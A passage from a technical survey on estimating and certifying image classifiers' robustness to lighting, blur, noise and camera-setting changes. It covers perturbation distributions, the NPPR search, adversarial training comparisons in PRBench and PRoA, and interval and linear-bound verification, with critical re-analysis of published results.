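All the estimators described so far take the perturbation distribution as given. More samples make the estimate of the failure probability under that distribution more precise, but they can't show that the distribution is wrong, and the confidence level 1 − δ doesn't account for that possibility.

Suppose the light on a scene can vary from a quarter of its normal level to four times that level, and a network fails on a picture whenever the light falls below half. If every factor between 1/4 and 4 is equally likely, the failure probability is

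(0.5 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25) = 6.7%.

Photographers measure light in stops, and each additional stop doubles the amount. In these units the range runs from −2 to +2, and the network fails below −1. If every value in that range is equally likely, the failure probability is 25%. The table adds two bell curves, both cut off at the ends of the range.

| Assumed distribution of the light | Failure probability |
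|---|---|
| Uniform in the factor | 6.7% |
| Bell curve in stops around normal light, standard deviation 1 stop | 14% |
| Uniform in stops | 25% |
| Bell curve in stops around −1 (dusk), standard deviation half a stop | 49% |

A uniform distribution depends on the unit used to measure the change, so it is not a neutral choice. If the network failed only below 0.4 of normal light, the two uniform distributions would give failure rates of 4% and 17%, and the choice of unit would decide whether the picture passes at a 5% tolerance.

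If the true distribution makes no value of θ more than M times as likely as the assumed one does, the true failure probability is at most M times the estimate. If an assessor assumes a uniform factor when the light is really uniform in stops, M is 5.4, so for an estimate of 6.7% the true failure probability is at most 36%. In the example it is 25%.

An assessor who keeps the sampled θ values and their results can also reweight the results for another distribution, as in importance sampling, without running the network again. With one to three parameters, it is even better to report where the network fails, because readers can combine a finding such as "fails below half the normal light" with their own lighting data. A failure rate such as "6.7%" can't be used this way.

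### Where a distribution can come from

Measurement is the most direct source of information about the operational profile, which describes how likely each condition is in use. Many cameras store the shutter time, sensitivity and aperture with each picture, and a motion sensor on the mount can record tilt and vibration.

Measurements have a sampling error of their own. Suppose an engineer takes one light reading on each of m independent drives. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the measured share of readings below any threshold is within

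√( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

of the true share, for all thresholds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 200 drives and δ = 5%, this is 9.6 percentage points. If 4% of the readings are below half the normal light, the true share could therefore be as high as 13.6%. Getting the error down to one percentage point takes about 18,400 drives. Thousands of frames from a single drive are a poor substitute, because they share the same weather and the same mount.

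Physical models and simulators can produce conditions that nobody has recorded. A sensor model can add the noise a given camera would produce. A simulator can render a street with the sun at any height, but someone still has to decide how likely each height is.

Wong and Kolter learn the changes from photographs instead. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), they train a generator, a network that takes a picture and a short list of numbers and returns the same scene in different light. They used a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings, and report a low approximation error of 0.006. Under the worst lighting they found in this set, the accuracy of a network that labels the materials in a picture fell to 27.1%, or 35.4% after adversarial training. The generator learns which lightings are possible, but random draws from it don't show how often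 each kind of light occurs on a road, because the photographers used the same 25 lightings for every scene.

### What a camera does in low light

PRoA's brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel value of a finished picture. A sensor in dim light behaves differently because it counts light particles, and the count varies by chance. If a pixel collects N electrons on average and the electronics add noise with a standard deviation of r electrons, the ratio of signal to noise is

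N / √(N + r²).

With N = 1,000 and r = 5, the signal-to-noise ratio is 31. It falls to 15 in a quarter of the light and to 1.7 in a hundredth. If software instead darkens the finished picture by multiplying every pixel value by 1/4, the signal and noise shrink equally, and the ratio stays at 31 apart from rounding. A digitally darkened picture is therefore much less noisy than a real photograph of a dark scene.

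Cameras also adjust to the dark through three controls, which Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. A higher ISO setting makes the picture brighter but can add noise, a longer shutter time lets in more light but blurs anything that moves, and a wider aperture lets in more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. If a turning car smears the picture by 2 pixels in 1/200 of a second, the smear grows to 8 pixels in 1/50 of a second. Colours also change when street lamps replace daylight.

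Less light changes a picture's brightness, noise, blur and colour together. PRoA tests brightness and blur changes separately, so it would miss failures that occur only when the two coincide. Sampling them independently would also be wrong, because it would combine the blur of a night picture with the brightness of noon. A better function would take the light level as its parameter and use the camera's exposure rules to work out the other changes.

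### Do synthetic changes predict real ones?

Baek and Park's group tested this in a dark room. They showed 2,000 pictures on a screen and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on and off and with many camera settings. They then trained several versions of a ResNet-50 and tested them on these photographs and on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of digitally corrupted pictures.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Real photographs |
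|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same plus strong digital changes | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| The same as the first row, with half the pictures replaced by real photographs | 51.8% | 55.8% |

The strong digital changes raised the synthetic score by 6.4 percentage points but did not improve the real one, which fell by half a point, too little to mean much. Real photographs in the training data helped, although part of that gain may come from using the same room and camera for training and testing.

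The photographs also show how much the failure rate depends on the distribution of camera settings. Baek and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 32.2% with automatic exposure, 50.2% averaged over 27 manual settings, and 80.1% with the best setting. The failure rates on the same 1,000 test pictures are thus about 68%, 50% and 20%.

None of these is a failure rate for a camera in normal use. Exposure varies by a factor of about 160,000, or 17 stops, across the 27 settings, and some of the photographs have lost so much detail that no network could be expected to recognise them. A screen also gives off its own light, unlike most objects.

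Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, repeated the work with objects that do not emit light, under six lightings. Averaged over twelve networks, automatic exposure scored lower than random settings on the screen (59.8% against 65.6%) but higher on the new photographs (34.2% against 21.4%). Fast shutter speeds often worked well for the screen but poorly for objects that depend on the light in the room. An assessor therefore cannot say which of two distributions of camera settings is harder without specifying what the camera is photographing.

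In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street picture. They tested each network on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the networks, where 1 means that the scores rise together in a perfect straight line.

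| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion from the first row, that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions, is too strong for estimating failure probabilities. An assessor can use a correlation to judge which networks are likely to do better, but the correlation could be perfect even if every network failed twice as often on real roads as on synthetic images. For brightness, it is a weak guide even to which network is better, since 0.270 means that the synthetic scores account for only about 7% of the variation in the night scores. One reason may be that the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker.

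An assessor can also leave out the change that matters most. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to CIFAR-10 pictures. Making the pictures 10% brighter changed the network's answer on 2.8% of them. Saving them as JPEG files at quality 75 altered the pixel values only half as much but changed the answer on 21.7%. PRoA's seven changes do not include compression, although many cameras compress their pictures.

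The choice of changes also affects comparisons. Kalita and Singh ranked combinations of network and data set by a score that reflects how stable the network's answers and confidences are. Rankings based on one type of change had an average Kendall correlation of 0.44 with the ranking based on all six, which means they put about 72% of pairs in the same order. Rankings based on three types put about 84% of pairs in the same order.

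### The lowest value over a set of distributions

An assessor who doesn't know the distribution could consider many and report the worst result. This is the idea of non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define for one picture as

NPPR(x) = the lowest value of 1 − p_D(x) over all distributions D in a chosen set,

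where p_D(x) is the failure probability under D. (Strictly it is the infimum, since the set may only approach the lowest value.) Every distribution in the set must keep the perturbations within the same limit. Averaging over pictures gives a figure for the network.

They compare NPPR with worst-case robustness, which they call adversarial robustness (AR) and score as 1 or 0 for each picture, and with probabilistic robustness (PR) under one assumed distribution. If that distribution belongs to the set, then

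AR ≤ NPPR ≤ PR.

The second inequality holds because the lowest value in a set can't exceed any other value in it. For the first, if no perturbation causes an error, every distribution gives a probability of 1, so AR and NPPR are both 1. Otherwise AR is 0, which can't exceed NPPR because NPPR is a probability.

How far NPPR lies above AR depends on which distributions the set includes. If it includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, that perturbation can be one that causes a failure, and Wang and colleagues prove that NPPR then equals AR. Allowing only continuous distributions changes little, because a narrow one fits inside any failing region with nonzero volume. Wang and colleagues prove a gap when the failures have zero volume, but this is rare in practice. To differ from AR, NPPR needs a limit on how concentrated a distribution may be, and its definition doesn't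 set one.

In practice, the researchers search among Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of K bell curves in many dimensions:

1. A small neural network reads features of the picture and returns the weights, centres and shapes of the K bell curves, in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions.
2. The program draws a random point from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the picture by interpolation, and squeezes each entry into the allowed limit.
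3. It adds the result to the picture and runs the classifier, which stays fixed.
4. It adjusts the small network to reduce the lead of the right label's score over the best wrong one. To make this possible by following gradients, it replaces the random choice among the bell curves with a weighted blend of them.
5. After 50 passes through the training pictures, it draws new perturbations for the test pictures and counts the right answers.

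The last step is plain Monte Carlo sampling on pictures that the search hasn't seen, so it gives a fair estimate for the distribution the search found. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16 levels out of 255 per pixel value, as shares of the pictures that each network classifies correctly without noise:

| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
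|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% | 0.01% |

For the ResNet-18, switching from uniform noise to the learned distribution raises the failure probability from 2.8% to 23.7%. The switch also moves it from best of the four networks to third. On one graphics card, the search took about 70 seconds per pass for this network, or nearly an hour in total.

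### Is the estimate conservative?

NPPR is lower than the figures for uniform or Gaussian noise, and Wang and colleagues call it a conservative estimator. But it overstates the minimum if the search stops before reaching the lowest value. The minimum is therefore no higher than about 76.3% but could be lower, so an assessor can use the figure to reject a network but not to approve one.

The paper's own tests show that the search stops short of the lowest possible result. They compare four versions, in which the distribution can depend on nothing, on the true label, on the picture, or on both. The paper states as a proposition that each added dependence should lower the result or leave it unchanged, because a program that can choose a different distribution for every picture can also choose the same one for all. The table gives the results for the ResNet-18 with seven bell curves, with and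 without a trainable version of the enlarging step.

| Distribution depends on | With enlarging | Without enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| True label | 64.9% | 36.9% |
| Picture | 84.2% | 69.0% |
| Picture and label | 76.3% | 51.8% |

With enlarging, the version that depends on the picture should score at most 73.3% but scores 84.2%. The version that depends on both, which the main results use, should score at most 64.9% but scores 76.3%. The proposition is sound, so the search must have missed worse distributions that were available to it. This table contradicts the paper's conclusion that stronger dependence "consistently leads to more conservative NPPR values".

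Without the enlarging step, the program can set each pixel value separately, and one version gets down to 36.9%. Wang and colleagues omitted this option from their main experiments because its training was unstable and it would hardly work for large pictures. The paper presents the enlarging step as a way to save computation, not as a fact about cameras, which weakens the case for defending the higher figure as the answer for a narrower set of smooth perturbations.

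Other results support this. The ResNet-50 scores 86.8% when the search uses the ResNet-50's own features, but 80.1% when it uses the ResNet-18's. In a small additional test with three bell curves, the estimate fell from 39% after 100 passes to 25% after 500 and was still falling. The main results used 50 passes.

Since AutoAttack found a failure on every picture for the ResNet-18, the true minimum over all continuous distributions is probably close to 0%. The 76.3% figure therefore depends heavily on the program's search method and how thoroughly it searched. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that a finite mixture is less conservative than their ideal definition. That caveat covers only the limited choice of distributions, not the possibility that the search fails to find the worst mixture.

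NPPR is also not a lower limit on robustness to changes outside the set. Wang and colleagues tested the mildest level of a standard motion blur, and 7 of 12 networks with ordinary training and all nine adversarially trained networks scored lower under the blur than under the learned noise. For a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the blur score was 33.8% and the NPPR estimate was 53.2%. This is consistent with the ordering, because blur can change a pixel value by more than 16 levels. But an assessor who took 53.2% as the network's minimum score under camera shake would greatly overestimate its robustness.

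### A version for lighting and camera position

The NPPR search covers only additive noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bell curves could represent conditions such as fog, motion blur or low light, but changes of at most 16 levels can't make a daytime street look like night. A functional version would have to search over distributions of θ and specify which are plausible.

One possible rule is that no value of θ may be more than M times as likely as under a reference distribution. If the distribution can differ from picture to picture, the highest failure probability for a picture is M · p(x), capped at 100%. In the exposure example, with a reference distribution uniform in stops and M = 2, this highest probability is 50%.

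Dusk affects all pictures alike, so using one distribution for all pictures is often more realistic. Suppose a network fails on 40% of pictures in the darkest of the four one-stop bands and on 10%, 2% and 8% in the others, and that the rate is constant within each band. The average failure rate is 15%. With M = 2, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst half of the range, the bands with rates of 40% and 10%, which gives a failure rate of 25%. This rate is again a conditional value-at-risk, but over lighting conditions instead of the losses on one picture. An assessor can find the worst distribution with a grid over θ instead of a neural network.

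For more complicated cases, *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) describes shifts in a distribution by a few interpretable parameters and approximates how the loss changes with them, so that a program can find the worst shift quickly. According to the paper, the result may be "overly optimistic and misleading" if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. An assessment that varies brightness but never compresses a picture would have this problem.

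An assessor who doesn't know how often each level of light occurs can still approve a picture by testing the four bands of light level separately. At a tolerance of 5%, with δ = 10⁻⁴ divided equally among the bands, each band needs 207 draws without a failure, or 828 in total, compared with 180 for a single known distribution. If all four pass, the failure probability is below 5% for every possible mixture of the bands. Three parameters with four bands each give 64 combinations, which need 261 draws each, or 16,704 in total. The assessor still has to assume how the light varies within a band, but this matters less as the bands get narrower.

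## Does training against attacks also make random failures rarer?

If a network's failure probability is too high, its developer can retrain it on harder pictures. Most such methods aim to resist attacks, and only a few aim to reduce the failure probability.

### Four ways to train

Adversarial training searches for an additive perturbation that maximises the loss on a training picture, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the loss while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues use ten steps for CIFAR-10, each of 2 levels out of 255, with a limit of 8 levels. There is a geometric reason to expect this training to help against random noise too. If it moves a flat decision boundary from 2 to 3 standard deviations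 of the noise away from a picture, the failure probability under Gaussian noise falls from 2.3% to 0.13%.

Training on random corruptions applies one random perturbation to each picture instead of searching for an attack. In PRBench, a pass through the CIFAR-10 training pictures takes 3 seconds with this method, the same as standard training, compared with 30 seconds for PGD.

Training on a risk measure uses several random perturbations of each picture and concentrates on the worst. Robey and colleagues minimise the CVaR, the average loss over the worst few perturbations. Their program adjusts a threshold until a chosen share of the losses lies above it, then trains the network only on those losses. PRBench uses 20 perturbations per picture, so with a 5% share the network learns from roughly the worst one in 20. A pass takes 61 seconds.

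*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AT-PR, which runs PGD several times to find different failures of the same picture. It measures the largest region around each failure in which every perturbation fails, then trains on the failure whose region is widest. Zhao describes the aim as finding the widest peak of the loss instead of the tallest. But width is a poor guide to probability when there are many dimensions. Even a failing region half as wide as the permitted one contains only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the possible perturbations of a CIFAR-10 picture. AT-PR is also the slowest of the four methods, at 160 seconds per pass.

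### What PRBench found

In PRBench (November 2025), Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on 229 networks, covering ten architectures and seven data sets that ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. For each correctly classified test picture, they drew 100 random perturbations, all additive, to estimate the average of 1 − p(x) and the share of pictures within the tolerance. PRBench gives no confidence bounds, and 100 draws are few for a tolerance of 1%. A picture passes if at most one draw causes a failure, so a picture with a true failure probability of 2% still passes about 40% of the time.

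These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. A noise size of 0.03 matches the limit used in training, and 0.12 is about four times that limit. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and its column covers all test pictures.

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Average of 1 − p(x), noise 0.03 | Average of 1 − p(x), noise 0.12 | Share within 1% tolerance, noise 0.03 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
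|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 89.82% | 0% |
| Random uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 94.90% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 92.56% | 0% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 98.24% | 44.01% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 98.01% | 46.34% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while training on random noise gives almost no protection against attacks. They suggest, as a "bold hypothesis", that separate methods for reducing the failure probability may be largely unnecessary in practice.

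AT-PR is only slightly ahead of PGD in this table. A PGD variant that searches for the perturbation that changes the scores most, rather than the one with the largest loss, does about as well. It reaches 99.63% and 94.72% at the two noise sizes, has 87.55% accuracy without noise, and takes 27 seconds per pass.

### Counting every picture

The two measures leave out 5% of the test pictures for the standard network and 16% for the PGD-trained one. The networks' scores therefore come from different sets of pictures, and the PGD-trained network's set probably contains fewer hard ones. Multiplying the average by the accuracy without noise gives the share of all pictures that a network gets right both without noise and with it:

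| Training | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Random uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At a noise size of 0.03, the standard network is nine points more accurate than the PGD-trained one. PGD training reduced the loss of accuracy due to noise from 2.2 points to 0.3, but it also lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by 11 points. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network is far more accurate. Adversarial training therefore does make random failures rarer, but it is worth the lower accuracy on unchanged pictures only if the noise is strong.

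Training on random Gaussian noise does at least as well as PGD training in all four columns, and it doesn't require searching for attacks. This advantage depends on the type of noise used in the test, which is uniform here. Under Gaussian noise of size 0.12, the same calculation gives 65.8% for training on Gaussian noise and 76.7% for PGD training.

The result also depends on the architecture. For a large vision transformer pretrained on other pictures, the standard version gets 86.7% of all pictures right under uniform noise of 0.12, and the PGD-trained version gets 85.6%. The PGD-trained version doesn't overtake the standard one within the range of noise that PRBench covers.

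One column in PRBench already seems to count all pictures. It gives how much higher the average is on the training pictures than on the test pictures, which is 11.4 points for PGD at a noise size of 0.03. If the test average were 99.63%, the training average would be an impossible 111%. With a test average of 83.5%, it would be a plausible 94.9%.

Robey and colleagues also count all pictures, and the CVaR method does best in their results. At a tolerance of 1%, 88.55% of CIFAR-10 pictures are within the tolerance for their CVaR network, compared with 82.32% for PGD and 79.17% for standard training. PRBench's objection to counting all pictures is that a stable wrong answer is not robust. That objection doesn't apply to Robey and colleagues' formula, which compares each answer with the true label.

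Calculated over all pictures, PRBench's figure for the PGD-trained network is 82.2%, close to Robey and colleagues' 82.32%. Its figure for the CVaR-trained network is 83.2%, still well below their 88.55%. Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the networks, because Robey and colleagues' CVaR network has an accuracy of 93.82% without noise and PRBench's has 89.91%.

### PRoA's three networks

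PRBench covers only additive noise. In PRoA, Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under functional perturbations. One had standard training, one had adversarial training with PGD, and one had perceptual adversarial training, which searches for changes that are small according to a model of how people see pictures. In each pair of figures below, the standard network comes first and the PGD-trained one second. Approvals use a tolerance of 5% and δ = 10⁻⁴.

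| Change | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, worst on the grid | Approved by PRoA | Approved, perceptual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.8% / 74.5% | 26.9% / 16.5% | 32.0% / 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Translation | 89.6% / 79.3% | 62.8% / 56.5% | 79.4% / 61.7% | 49.5% |
| Scaling | 86.9% / 74.4% | 45.4% / 34.4% | 67.1% / 35.9% | 24.7% |
| Hue | 89.9% / 55.1% | 76.9% / 57.6% | 79.6% / 55.7% | 57.9% |
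| Saturation | 93.9% / 76.4% | 92.3% / 74.5% | 96.4% / 80.3% | 77.3% |
| Brightness and contrast | 92.7% / 73.9% | 72.6% / 31.5% | 84.1% / 35.7% | 37.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 18.1% / 42.9% | 1.0% / 3.7% | 3.4% / 18.8% | 12.9% |

Both kinds of adversarial training reduced the approval rate for every change except blur. The figure for random hue changes with PGD training is probably an error, because it is lower than the accuracy under the worst change on the grid.

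Part of the difference comes from the attack-trained networks' lower accuracy on unchanged pictures. The paper lists 83.9% for the PGD-trained network, 82.4% for the perceptual one and 99.8% for the standard one. The last figure is too high for a test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and may be the accuracy on the training pictures. If the true value is about 95%, as in PRBench, the standard network is about 11 points more accurate on unchanged pictures than the PGD-trained one.

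Under random rotations, that lead shrinks to 2.3 points. PGD training therefore seems to have made the network steadier under rotation on average, yet PRoA approves less than half as many pictures. One possible reason is the margin test, which is stricter when the gap between the top two scores is small. Adversarial training tends to produce small gaps, because a network that still gets many attacked pictures wrong can keep its loss down by giving no label a very high score. The approval rate of 15.4% is below the grid accuracy of 16.5%, which suggests the margin test rejected some reliable pictures. But the failures may also be spread over more pictures, so that fewer pictures are within the 5% tolerance. PRoA doesn't report the gaps between scores, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

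For brightness and contrast, adversarial training made random failures more common, and neither lower accuracy on unchanged pictures nor the margin test can explain most of the difference. The two accuracy columns don't use the margin test, and the accuracy under the worst change on the grid still falls from 72.6% to 31.5%. Compared with each network's accuracy on unchanged pictures, random changes reduced accuracy by 10 points for the PGD-trained network but only about 2 for the standard network.

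Other researchers have found the same pattern with standard sets of corrupted pictures. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped networks with every kind of blur but made them significantly worse under severe fog and severe contrast changes. Training on Gaussian noise also made them worse in these two conditions, as *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) confirmed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training made networks much worse on ImageNet pictures, again mainly for fog and contrast.

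The strength of the attacks in training makes a big difference. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares limits from 2 to 12 levels on CIFAR-10:

| Corruption | Standard training | Limit of 2 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 55.3% | 58.6% | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| Fog | 72.4% | 74.4% | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Brightness | 83.1% | 91.8% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
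| Gaussian blur | 55.8% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 69.7% |

Training against attacks limited to 2 levels raises accuracy on all 17 corruptions in the paper. Accuracy on contrast and fog falls only when the attacks are stronger, so milder adversarial training might have done better in PRoA's comparison.

A likely reason for the harm is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels. Lowering the contrast to 30% shrinks a real edge of 20 levels to 6, which is less than the 8-level changes the network has learned to ignore. Blur mostly removes fine detail, which such a network relies on less.

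### Giving less weight to the worst attacks

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write it with a measure of how far apart two distributions are, but most of the terms cancel and leave

1 − p(x) ≥ 1 − (average loss under random noise) / (smallest loss at any failure).

A wrong answer means a loss of at least 0.69, so if the average loss under noise is 0.01, the failure probability is at most 1.4%.

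This bound rises as the average loss under random noise falls, and training on random corruptions already reduces that loss. The method in the paper instead generates attacks with noisy gradient steps and weights each attacked picture by e^(−β · loss), so that extreme attacks count for less. The researchers prove that this amounts to training on random noise if there are enough attacks per picture and the weights are exact. In practice they use one attack per picture and a much smaller β, giving 0.001 as an example. At that value, a picture with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of a picture with zero loss, so the method is very close to ordinary adversarial training with a different attack.

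For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise of size 0.2, the average of 1 − p(x) was 80.62% with weighted training, compared with 77.03% for PGD and 78.22% for AT-PR. Accuracy under a PGD attack was lower, at 32.53% compared with 45.80% for PGD training. For a larger network on CIFAR-100, removing the weights reduced the average from 67.12% to 63.98%. Weights that differ by about 1% can hardly explain such a gap, unless the experiment used a larger β. The comparison leaves out training on random noise, which the bound supports most directly. All the tests use additive noise.

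### Training on the expected changes

Developers can also train on the functional perturbations they expect, as Engstrom and colleagues did with random rotations and shifts.

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), tests changes in brightness on photographs of house numbers. A generator with two adjustable parameters learns to turn dark pictures into bright ones. Networks are trained on dark pictures and their brightened versions, then tested on real bright pictures. Two methods that draw the parameters at random reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% without the generator. A third method, which follows the gradient to find the most harmful parameters, did very poorly. With so few parameters, random draws already cover the range well, and a gradient search can get stuck, as it did on Engstrom and colleagues' rotated pictures.

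The benefit may be limited to the type of change used in training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), extra training on either blurred or noisy pictures helped with new pictures of the same type. It neither helped nor hurt with the other type, and accuracy on unchanged pictures barely moved.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a program that finds drones in pictures. Training on foggy pictures improved the program's accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, at every fog level, by as much as 0.32 in moderate fog, though it lowered the score slightly in clear weather. The score still fell from 0.515 in clear weather to 0.093 in the heaviest fog, which probably hides much of the drone's outline.

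None of these tests of functional changes estimates, with a stated confidence, how likely a network is to fail on each picture. A developer who retrains a network for fog or darkness would have to make that estimate afterwards. The developer should also repeat it for the other changes expected in use, because PGD training improved PRoA's results for blur but made those for brightness and contrast much worse.

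## Can a network be proved correct over a whole range of changes?

A developer who has retrained a network for tilted cameras can test it at thousands of angles, but it may still fail at an angle between two of them. A deterministic certificate rules this out because it is a proof that the network gives the correct label for every θ in the parameter range. It therefore needs neither a perturbation distribution nor a confidence level. A typical property to prove, from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), is that every picture slightly brighter or darker than a given photograph of a dog gets the label "dog". In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues already wanted guarantees for changes in camera angle and lighting.

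A range of angles contains infinitely many pictures, so a verifier, the program that looks for the proof, has to work with whole sets of pictures. It does this in two stages:

1. Enclose every picture that the transformation can produce in a simpler set, usually by giving each pixel value a lower and an upper limit.
2. Calculate limits on the network's scores over that set. If the right label's score is above all others everywhere in the set, the proof is complete.

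The simpler set usually contains some pictures that no θ produces, and the limits on the scores usually allow values that no picture in the set reaches. Either error can stop the verifier from proving a true claim, but neither can make it prove a false one.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Take a picture with only two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a brightness shift θ between −0.2 and 0.2. The pixels become x₁ = 0.6 + θ and x₂ = 0.4 + θ. The network has three neurons, each of which replaces a negative result by zero (an operation called ReLU):

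h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = max(0, x₁)

The right label's lead over the wrong one is 3.5h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Substituting the pixel values gives a lead of exactly 0.1 + |θ|, so the network is right at every brightness in the range. This direct calculation is infeasible for a real network. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so 8,000 of them allow up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

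Interval bounds give every number in the network a fixed lower and upper limit. Here x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Both pixels brighten by the same amount, so x₁ − x₂ is always 0.2, but separate limits lose that connection and allow any value from −0.2 to 0.6. The resulting lower limit on the lead is −0.8, and because this is negative, the bounds can't prove the network correct over the whole range.

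The methods CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) use linear bounds, which replace the fixed limits with linear functions of the input. θ then cancels in x₁ − x₂, so h₁ is exactly 0.2. Since x₁ is never negative, h₃ = 0.6 + θ is exact too. Only h₂ = max(0, 2θ) can't be represented exactly by a linear function, because it bends at θ = 0. The verifier has to replace it with a straight line that never lies above it, such as 2αθ with a slope factor α between 0 and 1. The lead is then at least 0.1 + (2α − 1)θ. With the usual choice of α = 0 or α = 1, this bound falls to −0.1 at one end of the range.

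Setting the slope α to ½ makes the proof work, because the limit becomes 0.1, the true minimum. Newer verifiers search for such slopes automatically. Splitting the range at θ = 0 and treating each half separately also works, because h₂ doesn't bend within either half.

| Method | Lower limit on the lead |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds, whole range | −0.8 |
| Interval bounds, 20 equal pieces | 0.01 |
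| Linear bounds with α = 0 or 1, whole range | −0.1 |
| Linear bounds with α = 0 or 1, two halves | 0.1 |
| Linear bounds with α = ½, whole range | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.1 |

### Brightness, contrast and colour

For a fixed picture x, PRoA's formula for brightness and contrast, (1 + θ_c) · x + θ_b, is linear in θ_c and θ_b as long as no pixels clip. A developer can therefore add it to the network as a new first layer that takes θ_c and θ_b as inputs. This makes the first stage exact, and any verifier that accepts ordinary networks can carry out the second.

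In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) studied this question for a prototype network from Airbus. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and sorts 32-by-32-pixel greyscale pictures into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly. For each of those 1,145, they tried to prove that it would stay correct under brightness shifts of up to half the full scale, contrast changes of up to 90%, and additive noise of up to 0.2, with or without a brightness shift.

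Contrast has a single parameter, and every contrast run finished. Noise can change each of the 1,024 pixel values separately. Even with limits of over six hours per run and 80 hours per picture, the analysis of noise and brightness finished for only 1,097 pictures. A proof for shifts of up to 0.3 also covers shifts of up to 0.2, and a failure found within 0.2 also lies within 0.3. Reusing results this way settled 59% of the noise and brightness cases without running the verifier.

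Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast, and find this reassuring. But noise of up to 0.1 includes a uniform brightness shift of 0.1 and, under their contrast formula, a 10% change in contrast. No network can therefore be more robust to noise than to brightness or contrast changes of the same size, so the only finding is how large the difference is.

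They also leave out clipping. Under a shift of 0.5, a pixel at 0.8 becomes 1.3 instead of 1. A proof for large shifts therefore covers pictures that cannot exist and leaves out the washed-out ones that a camera would record. This is easy to repair, because clipping a value y to the range from 0 to 1 gives

max(0, y) − max(0, y − 1),

which is just two more ReLUs per pixel value.

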